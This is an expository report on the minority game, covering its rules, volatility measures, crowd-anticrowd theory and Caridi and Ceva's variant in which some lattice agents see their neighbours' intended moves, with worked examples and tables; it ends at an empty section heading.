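# The minority game with partial local information: how a subset of informed agents changes collective efficiency

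## The minority game and how its collective efficiency is measured

In the minority game, an odd number of agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Physicists and economists use it as a minimal model of competition for something scarce, such as space on one of two roads, or a good price in a market where everyone must either buy or sell. Much of the research on the game is about how well the agents share out the winning places without anyone coordinating them.

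In the standard game, all agents see the same public record of past results. In *The Minority Game with interactions* (2004), Inés Caridi and Horacio Ceva also let a fraction of the agents see what certain neighbours were about to do. The population wasted fewer winning places than in the standard game when this fraction was small, and more when it was close to one. Interpreting this result requires the rules of the game and a measure of waste. Papers define this measure in two ways, which differ by a factor of four.

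### From a bar in Santa Fe to two sides

The minority game derives from a puzzle in the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994). Each week, one hundred people decide independently whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 go. They cannot confer beforehand, and they know only how many people came in past weeks. If everyone used the same forecasting rule, its forecasts would be wrong, since everyone would go whenever it predicted a quiet night.

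Arthur therefore dropped the assumption that people deduce the right answer. He gave each simulated person a few rules of thumb of their own for forecasting attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and had each act on whichever rule had lately forecast best. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 visitors and 60% forecast fewer, although the rules in each group kept changing. Arthur explained that an imbalance corrects itself. If 70% of the rules in use forecast more than 60 visitors for a while, only about 30 people would come, and the rules that had forecast something near 30 would then look more accurate.

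An average attendance of 60 can still involve a lot of waste, since a bar that alternates between 20 and 100 visitors has the same average. In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang, physicists at the University of Fribourg, simplified the problem to focus on these fluctuations. In *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, they moved the threshold to one half. This made the two choices symmetric, since staying home on a crowded night counts as a win just as going on a quiet night does. They reduced the public record to which side won, without the headcount, and replaced Arthur's rules of thumb with fixed lookup tables, which can be counted and assigned at random. They reported that Arthur's 60% threshold gave similar results and raised no new questions.

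### The rules

Three numbers define a game: N, the odd number of agents; m, the memory, or number of past results in the public record; and s, the number of strategies each agent has. If the sides are A and B, a history is a string of the last m winners, such as ABB for m = 3, and there are 2^m possible histories. A strategy is a table that assigns A or B to every history, so there are 2^(2^m) different strategies. That is 4 for m = 1, 256 for m = 3, and more than four billion for m = 5.

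A simulation then runs like this.

1. The program deals each agent s strategies at random, sets the score of every strategy to zero and makes up a random starting history.
2. Each agent looks up the current history in its highest-scoring strategy and picks the side it finds there. If two strategies tie, the agent tosses a coin between them.
3. All agents move at the same moment, without seeing one another's choices.
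4. The side with fewer agents wins, and each agent on it earns one point.
5. Every strategy whose entry for that history matches the winning side earns a virtual point, whether or not its owner used it.
6. The winning side joins the history, the oldest result drops out, and play returns to step 2.

Real points record how well an agent has done, while virtual points serve only to rank its strategies. The strategies never change during play, so an agent can adapt only by switching between them, which is why each agent needs at least two (s ≥ 2).

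Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, broke ties between an agent's strategies with a coin toss. Manuca, Li and colleagues, in *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, let the agent keep the strategy it had last played, and found that the tie-breaking rule does not generally affect the behaviour of the whole population. Both groups typically ran a game for 10,000 rounds, and up to 100,000 for the largest populations, and ran each setting 32 times with newly dealt strategies.

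### Three rounds by hand

Take five agents with m = 1 and s = 2. The history is just the last winning side, and only four strategies exist: "always A", "always B", "repeat" (pick the side that won last time) and "switch" (pick the side that lost last time). Suppose agent 1 holds always A and switch, agent 2 holds repeat and always B, agent 3 holds switch and repeat, agent 4 holds always A and repeat, and agent 5 holds always B and switch. The starting history is A.

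In round 1 every score is zero, so each agent tosses a coin to choose between its two strategies. The toss makes no difference for agents 4 and 5, because after this history both of agent 4's strategies give A and both of agent 5's give B. Agents 1, 2 and 3 each hold two strategies that disagree. If their coins put agents 1 and 2 on A and agent 3 on B, then A has three agents and B has two, so B wins. The strategies "always B" and "switch" both gave B, so each gains a virtual point.

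In round 2 the history is B. Agents 1 and 3 now prefer the switch strategy and go to A, while agent 2 prefers always B. Agents 4 and 5 have tied strategies, so each flips a coin. Suppose both coins come up A. Agent 2 is then alone on B and wins. The always B and repeat strategies each gain a virtual point.

The history is B again in round 3. The always B and repeat strategies have just scored, so agents 4 and 5 join agent 2 on B. Agent 1 stays on A, and agent 3 joins it after a coin flip. B is now the crowded side, so A wins.

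| Round | History | On side A | On side B | Winner | Virtual points afterwards: always A, always B, repeat, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1, 2, 4 | 3, 5 | B | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | B | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | B | 0, 2, 1, 1 |
| 3 | B | 1, 3 | 2, 4, 5 | A | 1, 2, 1, 2 |

B won the first time the history B occurred and A won the next time, because the agents whose tables had just scored crowded onto B. In large populations with short memories, the winning side after a given history alternates regularly, a pattern physicists call period-two dynamics.

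Agents in the standard game ignore the effect of their own move when they score the strategies they did not use. In round 1, for example, agent 1's unused strategy, switch, earned a virtual point for its entry B, but if agent 1 had played it, B would have had three agents and lost. Ignoring this effect still matters in a large population, as the equilibrium comparison below shows.

### Attendance, volatility and success rate

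Attendance is the number of agents who choose a given side, say side A, in a round. Its average over a long game is close to N/2 by symmetry, so the average is a poor measure of collective efficiency. Efficiency depends on how far attendance is from N/2 in a typical round.

Collective efficiency is how close the number of winners per round comes to its maximum, which is (N − 1)/2 for N agents. With 101 agents, the best possible split is 50 to 51, which gives 50 winners. A split of 25 to 76 gives only 25 winners, although 25 more agents could have joined the winning side without making anyone there worse off. In general, the number of winners is N/2 minus the distance of attendance from N/2. The success rate is the number of winners divided by N, so it is 49.5% for the near-even split and about 25% for the lopsided one.

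The usual measure is volatility, σ²/N, where σ² is the variance of attendance (its average squared distance from the mean) and N is the number of agents. Dividing by N makes populations of different sizes comparable. If 101 agents split 50 to 51 in every round, with the larger side alternating, σ² is 0.25 and volatility is about 0.0025. If they split 25 to 76, again with the larger side alternating, volatility is about 6.4.

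Lower volatility nearly always means more winners, but not always, because the number of winners falls in proportion to the distance from an even split, while volatility grows with the square of that distance. For example, if 101 agents split 50 to 51 nine times out of ten and 25 to 76 the tenth time, they average 47.5 winners at a volatility of 0.65. Agents who always split 47 to 54 have about a fifth of that volatility but slightly fewer winners. A small difference in volatility between two games with very different patterns therefore may not show which game has more winners.

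The natural yardstick is a population that ignores history altogether, with every agent tossing a fair coin in every round. Each agent then adds 1 to the attendance on side A with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The variance of that contribution is ½ × ½ = ¼. Since the tosses are independent, the variances add up, so σ² = N/4 and

σ²/N = 1/4.

This is the coin-toss level, at which 101 agents have a σ of about 5 and average roughly 46.5 winners a round, a success rate of 46%. When volatility is well below 0.25, there is some coordination, and the agents share out the winning places better than chance would. When it is well above 0.25, the agents would usually do better collectively by choosing at random. The exceptions are populations that leave many winning places unfilled only on rare occasions. For example, the agents who split 50 to 51 nine times out of ten have a volatility of 0.65 but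 still average about one more winner a round than coin-tossers.

### A factor of four

Many papers label the two sides +1 and −1 and add up the choices, which gives the difference in attendance between the sides. If n of the N agents choose A, this difference is 2n − N, so its variance is four times that of n. In the five-agent game, attendance on A was 3, 4 and 2. The squared distances from 2.5 are 0.25, 2.25 and 0.25, which average 0.92, or 0.18 per agent. The differences were 1, 3 and −1, and their squares average 3.67, or 0.73 per agent.

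| N = 101 | σ²/N from attendance on one side | σ²/N from the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 51 in every round | 0.0025 | 0.0099 |
| Coin toss | 0.25 | 1 |
| 25 to 76 in every round | 6.4 | 25.8 |

Savit and colleagues measured attendance on one side. *The Minority Game*, Moro's introductory guide for physicists, uses the difference in attendance between the two sides, so volatility is 1 when every agent flips a fair coin. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), which reports experiments with language models, uses the same convention. This report uses attendance on one side and divides by four any volatility from a paper that uses the difference.

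The formula and the numbers in Caridi and Ceva's 2004 paper do not match. The formula defines σ² as the average squared difference between the sides, which would put random play at 1. Yet the paper gives 0.25 as the expected value for a random set, and puts σ at around √(N/4) in the rounds where agents choose more or less at random. Both figures fit attendance on one side. An earlier calculation by Caridi and Ceva, in *Minority Game*, starts from the same formula and puts random choice at 1, so they had used both scales. Most likely, the 2004 numbers describe attendance on one side and the printed formula is a leftover, so this report uses the numbers without rescaling them. A mistake here would shift all their volatilities by the same factor, but it would not change which informed fraction did best, or whether the fully informed population did worse than the standard game.

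### What equilibrium theory predicts

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by deviating alone. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007), which relates the physicists' model to game theory, describes these equilibria. If every agent picks a side outright, the choices form an equilibrium exactly when the split is as even as an odd number of agents allows, (N − 1)/2 against (N + 1)/2. Agents on the smaller side are already winning, and an agent on the larger side gains nothing by switching because its move would turn the other side into the majority.

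The best collective outcome is an equilibrium, but many different equilibria achieve it. There are 20 with five agents and about 4 × 10²⁹ with 101, and they differ only in which agents choose which side. None stands out, and agents who cannot communicate have no way to settle on one. They also prefer different equilibria, because the larger side loses in each.

There is only one equilibrium in which all agents behave alike, and in it every agent tosses a fair coin. If the other 100 agents toss coins, both sides offer the same 46% chance of winning, so no agent can do better than tossing a coin too. The coin-toss level is therefore also the volatility of players who reason perfectly, know that the others do too, and have nothing to distinguish them from one another. Commenting on Arthur's paper much later in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, Kets observes that even when people face the bar problem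 every Thursday, it is far from clear that they would converge on an equilibrium, and that any stable state would have to involve lasting differences between them.

Agents in the standard game differ in the strategies they hold. Depending on memory and population size, they end up well below the coin-toss level or far above it, but they do not reach the near-even split. In *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, Challet, Marsili and Zecchina traced this shortfall to how agents score unused strategies. When they let agents credit each strategy with what it would really have earned, including the effect of the agent's own move, the population settled into a Nash equilibrium and lost much less. The correction to any one score is small, of relative order 1/√N, but it acts in the same direction every round.

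### Two things called efficiency

Economists call a market efficient when traders cannot use its past prices to make a profit. Physicists adapted the term to the minority game, calling a game informationally efficient if knowing the last m winners doesn't help predict the next one. This property has no necessary connection with collective efficiency. Suppose that after some history A and B each win half the time, and that the losing side always has 76 of the 101 agents. Nobody can predict the winner, but only 25 agents win each time when 50 could.

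Savit and colleagues ran games with 101 agents, each holding two strategies, and counted how often side 1 won after each possible history. With m = 4, side 1 won half the time after every one of the 16 histories. No agent won more than half of its rounds over the long run, and volatility was well above the level for random play. With m = 6, the history helped predict the winning side, some agents won more than half of their rounds, and volatility was below the random level. With m = 5, volatility was already below the random level although the history was still uninformative, so the two changes do not occur at exactly the same value of m.

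The predictability H is a standard measure of how much information the history contains about the next outcome. It is calculated by averaging the difference in numbers between the two sides over the rounds that follow each history, squaring each average, and taking the mean over all histories. H is zero if no history favours either side. Differences in opposite directions cancel in H because they are averaged before squaring, whereas the variance squares each difference first, so all of them count. Challet and colleagues showed that adaptive agents in effect reduce H rather than their collective losses. Agents who exploit every regularity in the history can remove them all and still move together from one side to the other.

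The original papers use "efficient" in two senses, which can confuse readers. Manuca and colleagues write of a "maladaptive, informationally efficient phase", and a table in Moro's guide labels the same region inefficient by one standard and efficient by the other. When Caridi and Ceva restrict most of their analysis to the "informationally efficient region", they mean games with many agents and short memories, where the standard game generally wastes the most.

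## Why agents with the same public information crowd onto one side

When a large population sees the same short history of winning sides, many agents hold the strategies that have recently scored well on it. They use those strategies in the same round, so they crowd onto the side that won last time and lose. Longer memories weaken this effect, and at a particular ratio of possible histories to agents, the population coordinates far better than it would if everyone chose at random.

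### The volatility curve

In the games that Savit and colleagues ran with 101 agents and two strategies each, volatility at the shortest memories is far above 0.25, the level expected if every agent tossed a coin. It also varies widely between runs that differ only in which strategies the agents received. As the memory length m grows, volatility falls to its lowest point at m = 6, then climbs slowly back towards 0.25 from below.

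The same group varied the population from 11 to 1,001 agents. With m = 3, σ grew in proportion to N, and with m = 16 it grew only in proportion to √N, as it does when agents choose by coin toss. The share of winning places left unfilled therefore shrinks as the population grows when m = 16, but stays the same when m = 3.

When volatility is plotted against z = 2^m/N, the number of histories per agent, the points for all population sizes fall on nearly the same curve. Volatility is roughly proportional to 1/z when z is small and levels off at the coin-toss value when z is large.

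Savit and colleagues put the lowest point near z = 0.5, but the estimate was coarse because memory lengths are whole numbers. With 101 agents, z jumps from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6. Manuca and colleagues tested values in between by merging some pairs of histories, so that a table could have, for example, 11 rows instead of 8 or 16, and this moved the estimate to about 0.35. The exact solution described below gives 0.3374 for two strategies per agent. The best memory length therefore grows with the logarithm of the population, from about 5 for 101 agents to between 8 and 9 for 1,001.

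### How a crowd forms and then loses

The left side of the curve comes from the period-two dynamics seen in the five-agent game. We can start with one history, h, in a large population with two strategies per agent, and assume for now that all strategies have equal scores.

1. The history h occurs. Half of all possible strategies give A for it and half give B. With scores tied, agents choose between their strategies by coin toss, so the population splits nearly evenly, with an error of order √N. Suppose B has slightly fewer agents and wins.
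2. Every strategy that gives B for h gains a virtual point.
3. The history h occurs again. An agent now goes to B if either of its strategies gives B. It goes to A only if both give A, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. About three quarters of the agents therefore choose B, and B loses.
4. Every strategy that gives A for h gains a virtual point. The scores are level again, and the next occurrence of h is like the first.

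In a real game, the agents' scores also depend on what happened after other histories. Lo, Chan and colleagues worked out this effect in *Theory of Networked Minority Games based on Strategy Pattern Dynamics* and observed that, in this region, a history affects the scores only if it has occurred an odd number of times, because an even number of occurrences cancels out.

Suppose h and one other history both have odd counts. A quarter of all strategies were right about both, half were right about one, and a quarter were right about neither. An agent plays the better of its two strategies. The chance that at least one of them was right about both is 1 − (¾)² = 7/16, and these agents all join the old winning side. For another 8/16 of agents, the better strategy was right about only one history. That history is h in half of these cases, so another 4/16 of agents join the old winning side, for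 a total of 11/16. Caridi and Ceva reached the same two fractions by counting over every possible pair of strategies.

Lo and colleagues' equations can be reduced to a simple expression. If κ histories have odd counts, including the current one, the share of agents who join the old winning side is

½ + C(2κ, κ) / 2^(2κ+1),

where C(2κ, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ things from 2κ.

| Histories with odd counts (κ) | Share joining the old winning side | Split of 101 agents |
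|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 76 to 25 |
| 2 | 11/16 | 69 to 32 |
| 3 | 21/32 | 66 to 35 |
| 4 | 163/256 | 64 to 37 |

If every second round split 76 to 25 and coin-tossing filled the rounds between, volatility would be about 3.4. Actual volatility is lower because other histories usually have odd counts too. Lo and colleagues assumed that each history is equally likely to have an odd or an even count at any moment. This gives a volatility for 101 agents of about 2.7 with m = 1, 1.9 with m = 2 and 1.2 with m = 3, all well above the coin-tossing value of 0.25. Their formula for the success rate gives 39% at m = 2, compared with 46% for coin-tossers, and their simulations with m = 1 and m = 2 closely matched the formula.

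Crowding gets worse when agents have more strategies to choose from. If every agent held every possible strategy, then at every second occurrence of a history the whole population would choose the side that won the previous time, and nobody would win. Manuca and colleagues calculated that σ² would be N(N + 1)/8 in this case, which gives a volatility (σ²/N) of 12.75 for 101 agents. They also found that in games with short memories, the agents with the most points were those whose two strategies were most alike. An agent with two identical strategies cannot follow the crowd because it cannot switch.

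### Why the crowd disperses when memories are longer

With longer memories, there are more histories, and about half of them have odd counts at any time. An agent's preference between its strategies then depends mostly on what happened after other histories, so the last result after h has little influence on it. For large κ, the excess over one half is close to 1/(2√(πκ)).

The crowd decides the outcome only if this excess is larger than the random error in the split, which is about √N/2 agents. Setting κ to 2^m/2 and equating the excess with the random error gives z of about 0.6. A rougher version of this argument by Manuca and colleagues gave a threshold of about 1. In Caridi and Ceva's simulations, the second outcome reversed the first more than half of the time up to z of about 0.7.

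The change is gradual. With 101 agents, Manuca and colleagues found that the second outcome was nearly always the opposite of the first when m was small, but only about 70% of the time at m = 5. Their approximation for small z,

σ²/N ≈ 1/4 + c/z,

with c about 0.1 for two strategies, reproduces the steep left side of the curve. It can never fall below 0.25, however, so it cannot explain why volatility dips below the coin-toss level. That needs some way for agents' choices to offset one another.

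### Crowds and anticrowds

Neil Johnson, Michael Hart, Pak Ming Hui and Paul Jefferies explained the whole curve in *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game* by counting how many agents use each strategy. The agents who use a strategy R form a crowd, since they all make the same move. Agents who use the opposite strategy, which differs from R in every row, form an anticrowd that always moves the other way. If n_R agents use R and n_R̄ use its opposite, their moves cancel except for the difference, |n_R − n_R̄|, which pushes attendance away from an even split.

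Pairs of opposite strategies behave nearly independently of one another, so their contributions add up like the steps of a random walk:

σ² ≈ ¼ Σ (n_R − n_R̄)²,

where the sum runs over the pairs. Many of the 2^(2^m) possible strategies differ from one another in only a few rows, and a much smaller set of 2^(m+1) strategies is enough to represent them. For m = 1 these are the four strategies of the five-agent game, in two pairs: always A and always B, repeat and switch.

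Suppose 101 agents each hold two strategies, with m = 2, so that there are eight representative strategies, and the strategies' scores put them in a strict order. An agent uses the top strategy if it holds at least one copy, which has probability 1 − (7/8)² = 15/64, so about 24 agents use it. An agent uses the bottom strategy only if both of its strategies are copies of it, which has probability 1/64, so only one or two agents do. The bottom strategy is the opposite of the top one, because whenever one earns a point the other does not. The crowd of 24 therefore has almost no anticrowd. Adding up all four pairs of opposite strategies gives a volatility of about 2.1, close to the 1.9 from counting odd and even histories.

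When z is close to the critical value, there are about as many representative strategies as agents, or somewhat fewer. Each strategy then has few users and its opposite has a similar number, so most of their moves cancel. In *Crowd-anticrowd model of the Minority Game*, Hart, Johnson and Hui attributed the dip in the curve to this cancellation. With m = 16 there are 131,072 representative strategies for 101 agents, so hardly any two agents share a strategy or hold opposite ones. Each agent is then a crowd of one, and the sum gives N/4, the coin-toss level.

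### Predictability and the exact solution

Crowd-anticrowd theory explains the size of the fluctuations. A second approach, based on the predictability H, explains why the curve has its minimum where it does. With ⟨D | h⟩ for the average difference in numbers between the two sides after history h, the formula for H is

H = (1/2^m) Σ ⟨D | h⟩²,

where the sum runs over all 2^m histories. In *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, Marsili, Challet and Zecchina interpret H as the information that a newcomer could exploit. If H is positive, then after some histories one side is emptier on average, and a newcomer could win by choosing it. The newcomer's own move would slightly reduce the advantage.

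The solution of the game for an infinite population with z held fixed extends the work of Challet and colleagues.

- A strategy's score depends on how it does after all 2^m histories, so agents' habits change only over stretches of about that many rounds. Over such a stretch, random fluctuations average out, and each agent can be described by how often it uses each strategy.
- Since the agents' adjustments reduce H, the long-run state of the game is the one in which H is as small as their fixed strategies allow.
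- The replica method, which physicists developed for magnets with randomly arranged interactions, gives this minimum averaged over all the ways in which the strategies could have been dealt.

For two strategies per agent, the minimum of H is zero when z is at or below 0.3374 and positive above it. Above this critical value, there are too few agents to remove every regularity from the record, and some become frozen, meaning they always play the same strategy. As more agents join, they remove more of the regularities, and volatility falls. Solving the equations at the critical value gives a volatility of about 0.03, roughly a ninth of the coin-toss level. The critical value rises with the number of strategies S, approximately as S/2 − 0.66, so agents with more strategies need longer memories to avoid the crowded region.

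The solution is less successful below the critical value. Divided by four to match the convention here, Marsili and colleagues' expression for volatility is

σ²/N ≈ H/(4N) + (1 − G)/4,

where G is 1 if every agent always uses one strategy and ½ if every agent uses its two strategies equally often. With H at zero, volatility could not exceed 0.125, but the standard game produces several times the coin-toss level at small z. The reason is that the calculation assumes that agents respond gradually to differences in score. In the standard game a lead of a single point is decisive, so many agents switch in the same round. Marsili and colleagues acknowledged that their theory omits this effect. They traced it to the agents' habit of ignoring their own effect on the result when they score unused strategies.

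The exact solution locates the minimum of the curve and describes the slow rise to its right, while the alternation of crowds explains the steep rise to its left.

### Does the history have to be true?

In *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* (1998), Andrea Cavagna tested whether agents need a real record of past results. In every round he replaced the last m results with a random string and showed the same string to all the agents. With 101 agents, averaged over 100 deals of the strategies, volatility followed the same curve as in the game with real histories, including the minimum. When each agent received its own invented history, coordination disappeared and the results matched those of agents choosing by coin toss.

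The experiment shows that the agents need a common signal to coordinate, but do not need to understand the past, and that m matters mainly because it sets the number of different signals. The result also fits the account of period-two dynamics. As Caridi and Ceva pointed out, a random string changes which row of the tables the agents consult, but the scores still record what happened the last time they consulted that row.

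Cavagna's stronger claim, that memory is irrelevant to all the main features of the game, needed two corrections. The first concerns long memories. In *Relevance of memory in Minority Games*, Challet and Marsili found that above the critical value, volatility is lower with real histories than with random ones. In this range, one side tends to win after some histories, which makes certain histories occur more often than others. The agents effectively face fewer histories, which is like having a smaller z, and a smaller z in this range means lower volatility. They found no difference below the critical value.

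In *Memory Is Relevant In The Symmetric Phase Of The Minority Game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents, with 1,000 runs for each setting. They found that real histories gave higher volatility than random ones when z was below about 0.2, and that the gap widened as the population grew. With 101 agents, differences between runs hid the gap, so the two curves coincided, as in Cavagna's simulations.

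The proposed explanation is that real histories keep the strategies' scores close together. At small z, a real record passes through every history about once in 2^m rounds. After twice as many rounds, each side has won once after each history, and all strategies have equal scores again. Random strings lack this regular reset, so the gaps between scores grow larger. Agents then stay with one strategy for longer, which makes the crowds a little smaller. With real histories, volatility at small z rises with N even at fixed z, so the single curve of volatility against z is only approximate in that range.

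In 2005, Ton Coolen published a mathematical analysis concluding that real and random histories are equivalent below the critical value. Ho and colleagues disputed this in *Comment on 'Generating functional analysis of Minority Games with real market histories'*, citing their simulations. The disagreement is about the size of the crowds, which form with either kind of history as long as every agent sees the same one.

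### What the public record leaves out

Below the critical value, no strategy of length m can exploit the crowd. Such a strategy has one fixed entry for each history, and the two sides win equally often after that history, so the entry is right only half the time. H is zero there, but because H is an average, it can be zero even when the outcomes follow a pattern. In *Mesoscopic approach to minority games in herd regime* (2011), Wawrzyniak and Wiślicki give the example of a history after which the winning sides strictly alternate. Anyone who remembered which side won the last time that history occurred could predict the next winner.

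The standard game at small z comes close to this example. An observer who counted how often each history had occurred would know when the count was odd and which side had won last time, and could expect most of the agents to choose that side. This requires looking back to the last occurrence of the same history, about 2^m rounds earlier on average, whereas the agents' tables cover only the last m results. Even one more result helped in Savit and colleagues' games with m = 4, where the last five results gave a clue to the next winner but the last four did not.

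Agents can anticipate the crowd by using a longer record or by seeing other agents' intentions directly. Caridi and Ceva let some agents see which side their neighbours were about to pick.

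## A model in which some agents see their neighbours' intended moves

In the standard game with short memories, up to three quarters of the agents may intend to join the same side, so an agent who could see a few of those intentions would have good reason to choose the other. Caridi and Ceva let some agents see their neighbours' intended moves because traders in a real market act on local information as well as on public prices. They varied the share of informed agents, p, from 0 (the standard game) to 1.

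### The rules

1. The program places the N agents on a square grid, one to a site, and joins opposite edges, so that the agent at the right end of a row sits next to the agent at the left end. Every agent then has exactly four nearest neighbours.
2. It deals out strategies as in the standard game and picks pN agents at random, who stay informed for the whole game.
3. In each round, every agent looks up the current history in its best strategy. The side it finds there is its intention.
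4. Each informed agent learns the intentions of those nearest neighbours who are also informed. It learns nothing about its uninformed neighbours.
5. If more than half of the intentions it sees are for one side, it goes to the other side, whatever its best strategy recommends. If they split evenly, or if it has no informed neighbours, it follows its best strategy.
6. All agents move at the same moment, and the side with fewer agents in the whole population wins.
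7. The program updates the points and the history as in the standard game, with one exception. An informed agent who won by going against its neighbours gives no virtual points to any of its strategies.

The informed agents respond only once, and simultaneously, to one another's first intentions, so an agent may react to a plan that its neighbour is dropping. Caridi and Ceva do not state this timing explicitly, but their account of the fully informed population depends on it, because in that case most agents see the same crowd forming and leave it together.

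An informed agent with informed neighbours can also pick a side that none of its strategies recommends. In the standard game with two strategies per agent, half of the agents have no choice after any given history, because both of their strategies recommend the same side.

### One round on a small lattice

In this example, 25 agents occupy a five-by-five grid, and six of them are informed. The current history has occurred once before, and B won that time. Nineteen agents intend to go to B and six to A, so about three quarters favour B, as in the first step of the crowding calculation. The table shows each agent's number and intention, with the informed agents in bold and an arrow wherever one of them changes its intended move.

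| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: B → A** | 2: B | 3: A | 4: B | **5: B → A** |
| 6: B | 7: B | 8: B | 9: A | 10: B |
| 11: B | **12: A** | **13: B** | **14: B → A** | 15: B |
| 16: A | 17: B | 18: B | 19: B | 20: A |
| 21: B | 22: A | **23: B** | 24: B | 25: B |

Agent 23 has no informed neighbour, so it follows its strategy and chooses B. Agents 1 and 5 are neighbours across the joined edge. Each sees that the other intends to choose B. A single neighbour counts as a majority, so both switch to A to avoid each other and end up on the same side.

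Agent 13 sees that agent 12 intends to go to A and agent 14 intends to go to B. Because its neighbours are evenly split, it follows its own strategy and goes to B. Agents 12 and 14 each see only agent 13, which intends to go to B, so agent 14 switches to A and agent 12 goes to A as planned.

Nine agents end up on A and 16 on B, so A wins. If the informed agents had kept their intended moves, A would have won with only six. The squared distance from an even split, divided by the number of agents, falls from 1.69 to 0.49. Agent 13 still loses, although it chose differently from its informed neighbours, because the winning side is the minority in the whole population.

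Finally, the uninformed agents add one virtual point to each of their strategies that gave A for this history. Agents 1, 5 and 14 won by going against their neighbours, so their strategies gain nothing. Agent 12's own strategy and its opposition to agent 13 both pointed to A, and it is unclear from Caridi and Ceva's wording whether its strategies earn the point.

### How often an informed agent sees anything

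The informed agents sit at random sites, so each of an informed agent's four neighbours is also informed with probability about p. The chance that none of them is informed is therefore about (1 − p)⁴, and the binomial formula gives the chance of any other number.

| Informed neighbours | What decides the agent's move | p = 0.11 | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Its own strategy | 63% | 32% | 6% |
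| 1 | The neighbour's intention, reversed | 31% | 42% | 25% |
| 2 | The neighbours if they agree, otherwise its own strategy | 6% | 21% | 38% |
| 3 | The neighbours' majority, reversed | under 1% | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | The neighbours' majority, reversed, or its own strategy if they split two to two | under 0.1% | under 1% | 6% |

At p = 0.11, nearly two thirds of the informed agents have no neighbour whose intended move they can see, so they play exactly as they would in the standard game. The share of agents who use local information is therefore smaller than the informed share p. It is p × (1 − (1 − p)⁴), which is 4% at p = 0.11, 17% at p = 0.25 and 47% at p = 0.5.

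An agent with one or three informed neighbours always sees a majority among them, so its own strategy never decides its move. Half of the informed agents are in this position at p = 0.5. When everyone is informed, each agent has four informed neighbours, and its own strategy decides its move when they split evenly.

A link is a pair of informed agents on adjacent sites, and the average number of links is 2Np². With 225 agents, that is about five links at p = 0.11 and 28 at p = 0.25, but the number varies with the random placement. Caridi and Ceva found that this variation has only minor effects when the number of informed agents is fixed, but they note that it matters much more for other types of interaction.

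### Linked agents settle on similar strategies

The exception in step 7 has an effect that is easy to miss. If two informed agents are linked only to each other and each holds two strategies, each always does the opposite of what the other intends.

Suppose the strategies they are using both give A for the current history. Both agents then go to B. If B wins, their scores do not change. If A wins, both agents lose, and each gives a point to all of its strategies that gave A, including the one in use.

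Now suppose the strategies in use disagree. Each agent then goes where it intended, because that is the opposite of the other's intention. One of them wins, and its strategies gain nothing because it went against its neighbour. The other loses and may have to credit its unused strategy, but never the one in use.

A strategy in use can therefore gain on its rival when it agrees with the neighbour's strategy and can only fall behind when it disagrees. Over many rounds, the pair should settle on whichever of their strategies agree most often. Acosta, Guala and Marenco (2008) analysed Caridi and Ceva's model in *Dynamics of a minority game with an additional layer of interaction* and found this tendency at low levels of interaction. The informed agents ended up playing their most similar strategies, those that differ in the fewest rows. Groups of similar agents, each with one strategy and no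 local information, could reproduce the resulting dynamics. The uninformed agents' behaviour also came to reflect the presence of the informed clusters.

### Volatility at different informed shares

Caridi and Ceva simulated populations of 225, 361, 1,089 and 3,721 agents. These are all squares of odd numbers because the game requires an odd number of agents and the grid is square.

The simulations used 225 agents and seven values of p, the share of informed agents: 0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.36, 0.54, 0.72 and 1. Each game ran for 100,000 rounds, and the first 10,000 were discarded. When p is small, volatility plotted against z, the number of histories per agent, falls to a minimum and then rises, as in the standard game, but the minimum is lower and occurs at a smaller z. A population with a few informed agents thus coordinates best with a shorter memory than the standard game needs, and at that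 memory length it wastes fewer winning places than a standard population of the same size does at any memory length.

The curve changes shape as p increases. At p = 1 it is roughly flat, so the length of the public record hardly matters, and Caridi and Ceva describe the population's use of resources as clearly worse than in the standard game.

To study the crowded region at small z, they fixed the memory at m = 2 and varied p in the three larger populations. They discarded the first 10,000 rounds for 361 agents and the first 50,000 for the larger populations, recorded the next 100,000, and averaged over 32 runs.

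The crowding is especially regular at m = 2. There are 16 strategies, which give 136 possible agents with two strategies each, including those whose two strategies are identical. A population of 3,721 contains about 27 copies of each agent. In *The Full Strategy Minority Game*, Acosta, Caridi and colleagues (2011) proved that in a standard game with exactly one copy of every possible agent, the outcome the second time a history occurs is always the opposite of the outcome the first time. In ordinary games, this period-two dynamics is very likely but not certain.

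To see how informed agents change this pattern, Caridi and Ceva calculated volatility separately for rounds in which the current history had occurred an odd number of times, counting the current round, and those in which it had occurred an even number of times. At p = 0, the counting method of Lo and colleagues gives an even-round volatility of about 12 for 361 agents, 35 for 1,089 and 120 for 3,721, compared with 0.25 in the odd rounds.

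The two volatilities divide the range of p into three zones.

| Zone | Volatility in odd rounds | Volatility in even rounds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (small p) | About 0.25 | Far above 0.25 | Period-two dynamics, as in the standard game |
| 2 (intermediate p) | No longer at the coin-toss level | Still higher than in odd rounds | Period-two dynamics breaks down |
| 3 (large p) | Same as in even rounds | Same as in odd rounds | No period-two dynamics |

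In zone 1, the informed agents are too few to change which side wins, but they make the crowds somewhat smaller, and volatility falls. The intermediate zone gets narrower as the population grows. With 3,721 agents, zone 3 starts at p of about 0.5, a value that reportedly depends only moderately on population size.

They call this value p*, but they use the symbol in two ways. In their results, p* is the informed share at which zone 3 begins, and in their conclusions it is the share at which volatility is lowest. The two may differ slightly, particularly in the smaller populations, where the intermediate zone is wide. Under either definition, p* is roughly half the population at m = 2. For 3,721 agents, it falls as memory increases from m = 2 to m = 5, and again at m = 8.

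### The entropy rate

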